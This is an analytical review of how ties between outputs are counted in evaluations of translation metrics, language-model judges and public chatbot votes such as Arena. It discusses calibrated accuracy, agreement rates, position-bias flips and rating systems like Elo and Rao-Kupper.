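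Calibrated accuracy needs a baseline. A large enough threshold turns every pair into a tie, so a metric's accuracy can't fall below the share of human ties. For English to German that minimum was 53.4%, and the best metric reached only 60.5%. Much of the metrics' accuracy also came from pairs in which both translations were nearly perfect. On Chinese-to-English pairs, the ties that the threshold introduced for Metric-X were mostly among its highest-scoring translations.

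Deutsch and colleagues suggest looking at ties separately. Precision is the share of a metric's ties that people also called ties, and recall is the share of human ties that are also ties under the metric. In the invented example, both are 100% at a threshold of 0.03. At a threshold of 0.10, recall is still 100%, but precision falls to 50%. Precision is the more relevant figure for a developer who plans to skip human review whenever the metric gives a tie.

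The procedure also sets its threshold on the same data it uses to rank the metrics. This is a reasonable way to keep the number of ties from deciding which metric ranks higher, since every metric gets the same help, but it doesn't give a developer a threshold to use on new translations. For Chinese to English, 23% of pairs were human ties in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year worked poorly in the other. The calibrated ties also don't form a consistent ranking. If three translations score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the third beats the first.

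### Translation contests in 2025 and 2026

WMT adopted calibrated accuracy for single passages in 2023 and still used it in 2025 (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, 2025). WMT uses soft pairwise accuracy to rank whole translation systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) explains that this measure replaces a right-or-wrong score for each pair of systems with a continuous score based on statistical significance. A metric then loses little for reversing the order of two systems that people could barely separate.

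Human ties in the 2025 contest may not mean what they did in 2022. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, people rated each translation on a slider from 0% to 100% after marking its errors. Two flawless translations might get 97% and 99%, and a metric that scored them as tied would be counted as wrong. WMT also limited human evaluation to the half of the source texts that the systems had translated most differently, which probably removed many real ties. Accuracies from the two years are therefore hard to compare.

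In the 2025 results, language-model judges were best at ranking whole systems, but simple metrics that measure similarity to a human translation did better on single passages. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs more analysis.

According to its 2026 task description, WMT has a separate task for detecting error-free passages. This could distinguish ties between two perfect translations from ties between two equally flawed ones, which calibrated accuracy treats alike.

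In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), one of whom co-invented tie calibration, propose a replacement for it. They object that calibrated accuracy ignores the size of differences, so a metric is penalized as much for missing a trivial preference as for missing a serious mistranslation. They instead correlate the metric's score differences with the human ones across all pairs of translations of the same passage. This method needs no threshold, because a tie is a difference of zero and a near-tie is a difference close to zero.

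One test of both measures used a metric that was deliberately given only the translation, not the original text, so it could detect clumsy wording but couldn't check the meaning. Calibrated accuracy ranked it sixth of 26 metrics for English to German, and the new measure ranked it sixteenth. Another test, on data from an earlier contest, treated two further rounds of human scores as metrics. Calibrated accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics, while the new measure ranked them first and second.

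This is good evidence that calibrated accuracy gives too much weight to small differences. However, a single extreme score can distort the new measure. It also doesn't directly test three-way verdicts, so evaluators still need something like pairwise accuracy to check whether a judge calls ties correctly.

### Agreement with ties included or left out

The treatment of ties matters just as much when researchers report how often two judges agree. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, an influential set of test questions for chatbots. They reported agreement both with all three verdicts and with only the pairs on which both judges named a winner. *MindTailor* (2026) recounts that people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties were included and 81% when they were excluded.

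Chance explains part of the gap, since judges agree by luck less often when there are three answers. But if both figures come from the same votes, most of the disagreement in the first setup must have been about whether to name a winner. Suppose two people both named a winner on a share x of the pairs. They named the same winner on 0.81x of all pairs, which can't exceed the total agreement of 0.63, so x is at most 0.78. They named opposite winners on 0.19x of all pairs, which is at most about 15%. They disagreed on 37%, so on at least 22% of pairs one person called a tie and the other didn't.

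Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. The 81% is how often two people pick the same winner when neither calls a tie, so it excludes the pairs that are probably the hardest to judge.

*MindTailor*, a paper on generating emotional support, compares its own judges against both figures. Its three language models agreed with each other on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties and on 82% to 91% without. These rates are higher than the human ones, but they come from different samples. If more of *MindTailor*'s pairs had an obvious winner, its judges could agree more often without being better judges.

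*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used a much more generous rule, counting a tie as agreeing with any verdict, to compare GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges of generated interviews. For one pair of generation methods, the two judges gave the same answer on only 30.5% of comparisons, but agreement rose to 86.5% under this rule. The 56-point difference is the share of comparisons on which exactly one judge called a tie. The judges rarely named opposite winners, but a judge that always answered "tie" would score 100% under this rule.

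*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot replies, takes the more sensible approach of reporting how often each of its eight language-model judges calls a tie, because large differences in tie rates change both raw agreement and kappa.

### Ties that a language model declares

A prompted language model can produce a tie in three ways. It may answer "tie", give both samples the same score when it grades them separately, or pick different winners when their order is swapped, which the evaluator then records as a tie. Many evaluations store all three under the same label.

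How often a model declares a tie depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge 13,952 pairs of short arguments. For each pair, a model chose "A", "B" or "Tie" for which argument was stronger logically, rhetorically and dialectically (how well it helps settle a disagreement). One prompt only asked the question, another added three worked examples, and a third listed criteria and told the model to think step by step. Crowd workers had called 14.4% of the pairs ties on logic, 17.6% on rhetoric and 15.6% on dialectic. The table shows the share of ties on logic for half of the models.

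| Judge | Plain question | With examples | With criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 1.0% | 92.1% |
| Llama-8B | 21.8% | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 50.7% | 11.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama-70B | 2.5% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.9% | 20.1% | 7.3% |
| Command-R-104B | 12.4% | 28.0% | 6.0% |

Larger models generally called fewer ties, but Command-R-104B, when given examples, called about twice as many as people did. A model that called few ties could still fail to tell the arguments apart. When Ocampo and colleagues added examples, Mistral-7B went from 81% ties to 1%, but it chose the second argument 94.6% of the time. With the examples for rhetoric, it chose the first argument 85.3% of the time.

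Llama-70B with examples agreed best with people, matching 53.0% of their verdicts on logic. Always answering "A" would have matched 44.6%. Ocampo and colleagues report a kappa of 0.49 for this model, which they call moderate, but they also report 0.29 for a random baseline, which should be close to zero. The published counts for logic give Llama-70B a kappa of only about 0.19. Some of the disagreement came from how few ties the model called. People called 14.4% of the pairs ties and the model only 3.8%, so on at least 10.6% of all pairs it named a winner where people had called a tie. The human verdicts were also noisy, since only one crowd worker judged each pair.

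Mistral-7B also gave the same answer to every question in three separate runs, yet with the criteria prompt it matched people's judgments only 22% of the time on average. Ocampo and colleagues had set the models to answer with some randomness, so perfect repetition over nearly 14,000 pairs is suspicious, and the runs may have shared a random seed. Even if the consistency was real, the low agreement with people shows that a judge's stability is weak evidence of its accuracy.

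To rank the arguments, Ocampo and colleagues replaced each tie with two verdicts, one win for each side. This gave each side half credit but counted a tie twice as heavily as a win. With a judge that ties on 92% of pairs, nearly all the information in the ranking comes from the other 8%, and the double-weighted ties pull the arguments' scores closer together.

### Ties from equal scores

When a model scores samples separately, many ties occur because it uses only a few different scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* studied a common use of these scores, in which a developer generates several replies to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. The table compares separate scoring with direct comparison on the same 7,000 pairs.

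| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Effectively correct choices | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

"Effectively correct" counts each tie as half right, since a developer who must pick between two tied replies chooses the better one about half the time. Recovery is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves, so 0% is no better than random and 100% is perfect. The 7,000 pairs included 500 in which one reply was deliberately unhelpful, and these easy pairs inflated the recovery figures for both methods.

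These results are strong evidence against treating every tie as real equality. Separate scoring tied about 4,190 pairs, and the reference verdict favoured one reply in 87% of them. If those replies had really been equal, direct comparison should have matched the reference about half the time, but it matched 78.5% of the time. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* also reports that direct comparison was 66.3% accurate where the reference difference was small and 94.1% accurate where it was large, so some replies with equal scores seem to have differed quite obviously.

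The same evidence doesn't apply to ties that GPT-5 declared in direct comparison. There were only about 270, and the samples in those pairs may well have been closer in quality than those in the other pairs.

Breaking ties also does not necessarily make judgments better. In the paper, averaging five scores for each reply cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised the judge's accuracy in choosing the best reply only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Adjusting scores for reply length broke ties too. It improved recovery by an average of 2.6 points across five judges, but made the scores agree less often with the reference on which of two replies was better.

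Direct comparison didn't always do better than separate scoring either. In a small test with four replies per prompt, judges compared all six possible pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores, over 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores, over 40 prompts. Comparisons did better in a larger test on 3,741 prompts, with recovery of 51.3% against 20.7% for scores, but that test lacked verdicts for many of the pairs. GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was about 21% in the large tests and 80% in the small one, so the small test must have differed in more than its size. The evidence that comparison works better is strong for isolated pairs but weak for choosing among four replies.

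### Verdicts that flip when the samples swap places

Language models often favour whichever sample comes first, or whichever comes second. A common remedy is to ask for each verdict twice, with the samples in opposite orders, and record a tie if the winner changes. Li, Mu and colleagues did this for AI agents, and Shibata and Miyamura for essays.

Suppose a judge picks sample A with probability $p_1$ when A comes first and $p_2$ when A comes second, and the two verdicts are independent. Then A wins both times with probability $p_1p_2$, B wins both times with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, and the remaining pairs count as ties. The three invented judges below never output "tie" themselves.

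| Judge | Picks A when first | Picks A when second | A wins | B wins | Recorded as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the first position | 90% | 60% | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Inconsistent but unbiased | 75% | 75% | 56% | 6% | 38% |
| Always picks the first | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A flip shows that the judge detected too small a difference between the samples to outweigh its position bias and inconsistency. The samples may still differ greatly in quality, since the last judge would flip even if one sample were excellent and the other gibberish.

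The tie label also doesn't show why the verdict flipped. The first two judges have similar shares of ties, but one needs a correction for bias and the other needs more repetitions. An evaluator who keeps the original verdicts, not just the ties, can distinguish them. The biased judge picks the sample shown first both times on 36% of pairs and the sample shown second both times on 6%, while the unbiased judge does each on about 19%. Asking twice in the same order would also help, because a verdict that changes without a swap can't have changed because of position.

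Half credit suits these ties better than it suits most others. If each flip counts as half a win for each side, A's score is exactly $(p_1+p_2)/2$, the average of its win rates in the two orders, which is 75% for both of the first two judges. Dropping the flips would give 93% and 90%, which greatly overstates how often either judge prefers A.

The number of flips can differ greatly from the number of declared ties. With examples, Mistral-7B declared ties on 1% of pairs and chose the second argument on 94.6%. If it had behaved the same way after a swap, it would have picked the second position both times on at least 89% of pairs, and the evaluator would have recorded these as ties. A verdict that stays the same after a swap can still be wrong, because a judge that favours long replies will pick the longer one in either order.

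Combining verdicts from several runs or judges creates similar ties. Ocampo and colleagues recorded a tie when a model gave three different answers in three runs. *LLMAdBench* did so when no single answer was the most common among its eight judges. A four-to-four split between the two replies, the strongest possible disagreement, therefore got the same label as a unanimous verdict of a tie. The combined verdict of the eight judges matched people's verdicts on only about half of the held-out pairs. *LLMAdBench* warns that adding more language-model judges doesn't necessarily add independent opinions.

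### Taking the option away

Few experiments compare the same prompted judge with and without a tie option. In the GenArena test mentioned earlier, removing the option raised an image judge's accuracy from 54.9% to 83.9%. The test used only pairs with a clear winner, so every tie counted as an error and removing the option was likely to raise accuracy.

The judge's ties made up at most 45.1% of its answers, since all the correct answers named a winner. If its other answers stayed the same without the tie option, the 29-point gain means that it picked the correct winner in at least 64% of the comparisons it had called ties. Like the people who counted dots, the judge had useful leanings that it didn't report when it could answer "tie".

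But a judge forced to pick a winner gets every truly equal pair wrong, and whether that matters depends on how many such pairs there are. Suppose the GenArena judge would recognise 80% of equal pairs if it could call ties. If a share s of pairs are equal, its pairwise accuracy would be 0.549(1 − s) + 0.8s with the tie option and 0.839(1 − s) without it. The two accuracies match when s is about 27%. On those assumptions, forced choice would be more accurate on the argument data, where people called ties on 14% to 18% of pairs, and less accurate on the 2022 translation data, where they called ties on 42% to 53%.

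### Answers that are equally good by design

To test whether a judge recognizes ties, researchers need samples known to be equal. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* supplies them through questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

Models that were good at choosing the best answer did not always score well on the Ties subset. The top model overall in the 2025 results, a version of Skywork-Reward, scored 81.2 on Ties, while LMUnit, a prompted judge based on Llama 3.1, scored 90.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 on recognising on-topic answers but only 67.2 on Ties.

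These scores don't show whether a judge would declare a tie. The benchmark's developers tried two prompts for language-model judges, one asking for the best of four answers and one asking for a separate rating of each. The rule for the Ties subset compares the gaps between scores, so only the ratings can satisfy it. A judge might rate "red" and "green" almost equally and still pick "red" every time in a direct comparison. The questions also have short factual answers, so it is much easier to establish that two of them are equal than it would be for two stories.

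*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists Ties among the six categories of RewardBench 2, the benchmark it uses. *Beyond Rubrics* omits this category from its RewardBench 2 results, so they don't show how its judges treat equally good answers.

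## What ties mean in public votes on chatbots

Public votes on chatbots have no answer key, unlike the test questions in RewardBench 2, whose answers are known to be equally good. On Chatbot Arena (since renamed LMArena and then Arena), a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before the site reveals which models they were. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) describe four voting buttons: one for each answer, "tie", and "both are bad", which the site added on 29 April 2023. In the 1.26 million votes they studied, about 19% were ties and 17% were "both are bad". Published figures for ties on the site therefore range from a fifth to over a third, depending on whether researchers count the two together.

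LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with the same four outcomes. Arena's later instructions, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, ask visitors to vote for the response they prefer but don't list the buttons. One newer kind of vote has no tie option. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two random models since March 2026. People can skip the vote, and Arena discards skips, so every vote it keeps has a winner. These votes have counted towards the rankings since May 2026.

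Arena's *FAQ* says that votes feed a Bradley-Terry model, but not how ties are handled. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, links to the ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. The worked example there feeds the model every vote from the 2025 release, including both kinds of tie. Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie, so the code has to convert ties into something else. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's rule as half a win for each side, as do Ameli and colleagues. A user in *Human level representation?*, an online discussion, quotes early rating code that gave "both are bad" the same half credit, but Arena's policy and FAQ don't confirm that Arena still does this.

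Arena also uses "tied" in a second sense, unrelated to the tie button, for two models whose possible ranks overlap once the margins of error are taken into account.

### Ratings that ignore ties

Elo and similar rating systems treat a tie as evidence that the two models are equally able, so they move the models' ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this improves the ratings. The study used 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models that search the web and 30,000 on 17 models that answer questions about images. Ties made up 30% to 40% of each set.

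The researchers went through the votes in the order people had cast them, predicting each outcome from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They tested Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a version of Bradley-Terry that updates after every vote. They ran each system in three ways: updating on every vote, skipping the updates for ties, and skipping the same number of updates at random. The random skipping showed whether any change came merely from using less data.

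Every version had to predict ties, even the one that never learned from them. TrueSkill has a built-in margin for this. For the other three rating systems, Tang and colleagues predicted a tie whenever the models' expected scores were close enough. Under Elo, for example, chatbots rated 1520 and 1500 have expected scores of 0.53 and 0.47, a difference of 0.06, so a margin of 0.10 makes the prediction a tie. Chatbots rated 1600 and 1400 are far outside that margin. Tang and colleagues picked the margin that worked best on the first 5% of votes when the system learned from ties, then used it for the other versions too, which if anything favoured the usual rule.

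| Rating system | Search, learning from ties | Search, ignoring ties | Images, learning from ties | Images, ignoring ties | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 0.7% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% | 0.5% |

The percentages are the share of outcomes predicted correctly. The last column also covers the text votes and a second measure, accuracy at predicting the winner when the vote wasn't a tie. Ignoring random votes changed the averages by at most 0.1%. Of 23 comparisons between learning from ties and ignoring them, 18 showed a statistically significant gain.

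The gains are consistent but small, about one percentage point for Bradley-Terry on the search votes. None of the systems predicts votes well. A system that always predicted a tie would be right 30% to 40% of the time.

Tang and colleagues found that ratings that ignored ties were better at predicting both winners and ties, at every balance between the two. They varied the margin to check whether ignoring ties had improved predictions of winners only by making predictions of ties worse.

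The experiment doesn't settle why ignoring ties helps. Elo moves ratings by a fixed step size, K, so they never stop fluctuating. If two closely matched models tie in a third of their votes, ignoring the ties widens their long-run rating gap by about 50%, because the half credit each model gets for a tie no longer narrows it, but increases the random fluctuation by only about 22%. The better model is therefore ahead more often. Cutting K by a third while still counting ties would have the same benefit. Removing random votes doesn't control for this, because it changes neither K nor the share of ties.

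Tang and colleagues describe tuning the margin but not the step size, K, so part of Elo's 3% gain may have come from K being too large. Glicko-2 and TrueSkill, which take smaller steps as a rating becomes more certain, gained least. Arena fits its published ranking to all the votes at once, which leaves much less random fluctuation to remove, so a similar gain there seems unlikely.

### Easy questions and close ratings

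Tang and colleagues suspected that ties reflect the question more than the models. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every model will answer correctly, so a fair-minded voter will call a tie even if one model is much better overall.

Researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the questions behind 3,000 text votes from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were more common on the easiest questions (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (risk ratio 1.35). If 35% of votes on other questions were ties, a ratio of 1.37 would mean that about 48% of votes on the easiest questions were ties. Votes on the most subjective questions were less likely to be ties, perhaps because people react strongly to creative writing. The grades in between made no significant difference.

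This supports their suspicion, but only at the ends of the scale. They don't report checking GPT-4.1's grades against people's, and a question that is easy for GPT-4.1 may not have been easy for the weaker models in the set. The two effects may also be largely the same, since a question about a capital city, for example, is both very easy and very objective. People who ask trivial questions to try out the site may not read the answers closely, which would also produce ties.

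Tang and colleagues also compared the share of ties with the gap between the two models' ratings across all 106,000 text votes. Ties were less common only among the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, and only slightly, with risk ratios between 0.89 and 0.96. They take this as further evidence that a tie doesn't indicate equal ability.

That conclusion is too strong, because the standard statistical models also predict a weak relationship between ties and closeness unless the gaps are large. Suppose two equally good chatbots tie 35% of the time. In the Rao-Kupper model, the share of ties falls to 34% when one chatbot is better by the equivalent of 50 Elo points, to 33% at 100 points and to 26% at 200. A drop from 35% to 33% is a risk ratio of 0.93. So if the chatbots in most pairs were within about 100 points of each other, Tang and colleagues found roughly what the Rao-Kupper model, in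 which ties do depend on closeness, would predict. In the example ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, only 63 points separate first place from tenth.

The tie rate also varies with the models being compared. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found ties in 44% of votes between versions of one model, 43% between different sizes of one model, and 35% between unrelated models, counting "both are bad" as a tie. Related models tend to have closer scores, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because different sizes of one model tied more often than unrelated models at every level of closeness, and versions did so at three of the four levels. Pairs of models with more similarly worded answers also tied more often, with a correlation of about 0.4.

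Question difficulty can't be the only cause of ties. Two models from one developer may tie because they gave almost the same answer, which is about the closest these votes come to a true tie.

When people did choose between two versions of a model, they favoured the better one more often than its score would predict. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues express this effect as a multiplier on the log-odds of winning. For versions of one model, the multiplier was 1.37 with ties dropped, which would turn a predicted 70% into 76%. Versions tie so often that much of the effect disappears when ties count as half wins, and the multiplier falls to 1.19. A developer testing whether a new version beats the old one could therefore get a noticeably different answer depending on the rule for ties.

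### A true tie that says little about ability

When voters compare two chatbots' answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?", a tie can be accurate but provide almost no evidence about how the models compare. Whether such a tie should affect the models' ratings depends on what the ratings are for.

Suppose 30% of questions are so easy that every pair of models ties, and the stronger of two models wins 60% of the rest. It scores 57% if a tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are ignored. The 60% score is the better guide to which model to use for hard work, but the 57% score better reflects how much an ordinary visitor would gain by switching to the stronger model, because they would gain nothing on 30% of questions.

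These findings don't justify removing the tie button, since without it undecided visitors would have to guess or leave. Tang and colleagues left ties out of the updates, but they could do that only because people had been able to record them. Bakshi and colleagues predicted new votes better when they kept ties and gave them their own probability, although the order of the ranking hardly changed. Ties therefore help predict when people will call a tie, but add little to what the other votes show about which model is better.

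Arena's newer votes from one-model chats come close to the rule Tang and colleagues favour, since a skip has no effect on the ratings. But a skip is less informative than a tie, because the visitor may have found the answers equally good or may have wanted to get on with the conversation. LMArena has also told visitors to its ordinary comparisons that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure, so some undecided visitors there leave no record.

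Mixing the two kinds of vote is a problem because they score the same results on different scales. In the earlier example of 40 wins, 40 ties and 20 losses, a model scores 60% if ties count as half a win, but 67% if people skip the tied pairs. Arena corrects the newer votes for bias towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat, but neither correction accounts for the missing ties.

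A tie can also affect the next vote. On the 2025 version of the site, visitors could continue a conversation with two new models after voting. If the visitor had picked a winner, LMArena gave both new models the winning reply as context. After a tie or "both are bad", each new model instead got the previous reply from its own side, so the next vote compared models that were continuing different conversations. After "both are bad", both models were also continuing from replies the visitor had just rejected. About 30% of votes in the 2025 data came after the first vote in a conversation.

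### When both answers are bad

Tang and colleagues treat every vote that isn't a win as a draw, and their draw rate of 30% to 40% is about the combined share of "tie" and "both are bad" votes. If they did merge the two, their results for difficulty are harder to interpret. Easy questions should produce more plain ties and hard ones more "both are bad" votes, so the combined share could look flat across most of the difficulty scale even if difficulty strongly affected each type of vote.

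In the model that Chen and colleagues use for Arena votes, a voter chooses "Both are bad" when even the better answer falls below some acceptable standard. The vote doesn't mean the answers are equal, because one could be much better than the other.

That standard has also changed. Chen and colleagues looked only at models that stayed the same, such as dated versions that a company keeps fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of plain ties did not change, and the stronger model's share of the decisive votes did not change in 2024.

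People seem to have become harder to please as better models came out. The same trend appears among votes from the same network address over time, and it remains after Chen and colleagues account for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. They can't entirely rule out that people's questions became harder in ways these measures don't capture.

Counting ties as half a win, this drift would shrink the gaps between models even though nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose the stronger model wins 65% of decisive votes, 19% of all votes are plain ties, and "both are bad" rises from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes. The stronger model's score falls from 59.8% to 58.7%, and its lead falls from about 69 Elo points to 61. Dropping both kinds of tie would avoid this, as would treating "both are bad" as a separate outcome in the rating model.

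Others have handled the "both are bad" button in different ways. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a recoded version of the 2025 votes, gives a plain tie half a point but scores "both are bad" as zero, the same as a loss. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival site that replaces the plain tie with "both good" and "both bad". When ChuckMcSneed asked another site, Judge Arena, for the button in *Add "both bad" option*, its developers objected that the first answer, the second answer and "tie" already cover every possibility, and that adding "both bad" would invite "both good" and "both mediocre" as well.

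They are right about comparison, since one answer is either better than the other, worse or neither. But another user had complained that both models sometimes gave high marks to something that deserved a low one, and that there was no way to penalise them for it. A comparison can't record that both answers were wrong, however it handles ties. A separate question about whether either answer was acceptable would cover both needs without giving "tie" two meanings.

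### A tie tendency for each question

If some questions produce more ties than others, a model can learn which ones. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) gives every question its own chatbot ratings and its own Rao-Kupper tie parameter.

A question's tie parameter changes how much a tie affects the ratings. If two chatbots differ in quality by 1, they would tie 7% of the time on a question with a tie parameter of 1.2 and 58% of the time on one with a tie parameter of 5. When the model is fitted, a tie on the first question pulls their scores together about 1.5 times as strongly as a win for the better chatbot pushes them apart. On the second question, a tie pulls less than half as strongly as a win pushes, because a tie was already likely. With half credit, a tie pulls about 0.86 times as strongly as a win pushes on either question.

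This seems a better response to Tang and colleagues' findings than ignoring every tie, because a tie on a question that usually separates chatbots is evidence that the two are close. But people almost never ask the same question twice in the same words, so the model has to estimate the tie parameter from similar questions. If the estimate is wrong, the model will discount ties it should have counted.

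*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also has a version that treats "both are bad" as a separate outcome. It adds an imaginary bad chatbot with a rating fixed at zero. The lower two real chatbots are rated on a question, the more likely voters are to reject both. Ratings from comparisons normally have no fixed zero, so adding one gives them something like an absolute scale. But the drift that Chen and colleagues found would move the zero, so an unchanged chatbot would seem to get worse unless the analyst corrected for the date. When Chen and colleagues tested such a correction, using votes on other unchanged models from the same month, the average rise in "both are bad" fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

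### Choosing questions that produce fewer ties

Another approach is to avoid ties before anyone votes. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, tried to predict which questions would separate two models, so that paid judges could start with those. They collected both models' answers, then ranked the questions by how different the answers were. They measured this difference by comparing, position by position, the probabilities each model had assigned to its own words, rather than the words themselves.

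Up to ten people judged each pair, and "both good", "both bad" and near-even splits all counted as ties. In comparisons between two sizes of Google's Flan-T5 model, the top fifth of questions ranked by the best measure produced 54.6% fewer ties than a random selection. Boubdir and colleagues put that figure, by far their best result, in their summary. For two sizes of another model, Dolly, the same measure produced 22.4% fewer ties. For Flan-T5 against Dolly, it produced 1.4% more, while the other measure produced 9.9% fewer. Unrelated models tied less often to begin with, so there were fewer ties to remove.

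A reduction as large as the one seen with Flan-T5 would still be useful. If 40% of random pairs ended in ties, a 54% cut would lower that share to about 18%. Collecting the 731 decisive verdicts needed to detect a 56% win rate would then take about 900 pairs instead of 1,200.

Boubdir and colleagues also report that Elo ratings based on a random 30% of the questions sometimes put the wrong model first, while their ordering of the questions got it right. For Flan-T5, the gap on the full data was 65 points, so that is a real error. For Dolly, the gap was under 6 points, so the higher-rated model would be expected to score only 50.8%, and reversing the two would hardly matter.

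Questions that produce ties are still useful. Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are easy and always end in ties, and a new model wins 240 of the other 400 and loses 160. Its win rate is 60% on the harder questions alone, but 54% over all 1,000 if ties count as half a win. A developer who reported only the 60% would exaggerate how much difference the new model makes to most users. Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that their ordering may under-represent the questions that show the best and the worst a model can do. They recommend it for deciding which questions to judge first on a limited budget, not which to leave out.

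How the questions are chosen also affects which failures go unnoticed. If a new model started getting an easy question wrong, its answer would probably differ from the old model's, and a method based on differences might give that question higher priority. A fixed set of hard questions wouldn't include it. In November 2025 Arena introduced a ranking based on such a set, the most demanding 5.5% of its questions, and reported that it separates models more sharply. Neither method would be likely to catch an easy question that both models get wrong in the same way. If someone did put that question to the models, a voter who saw the two answers might well press "both are bad".
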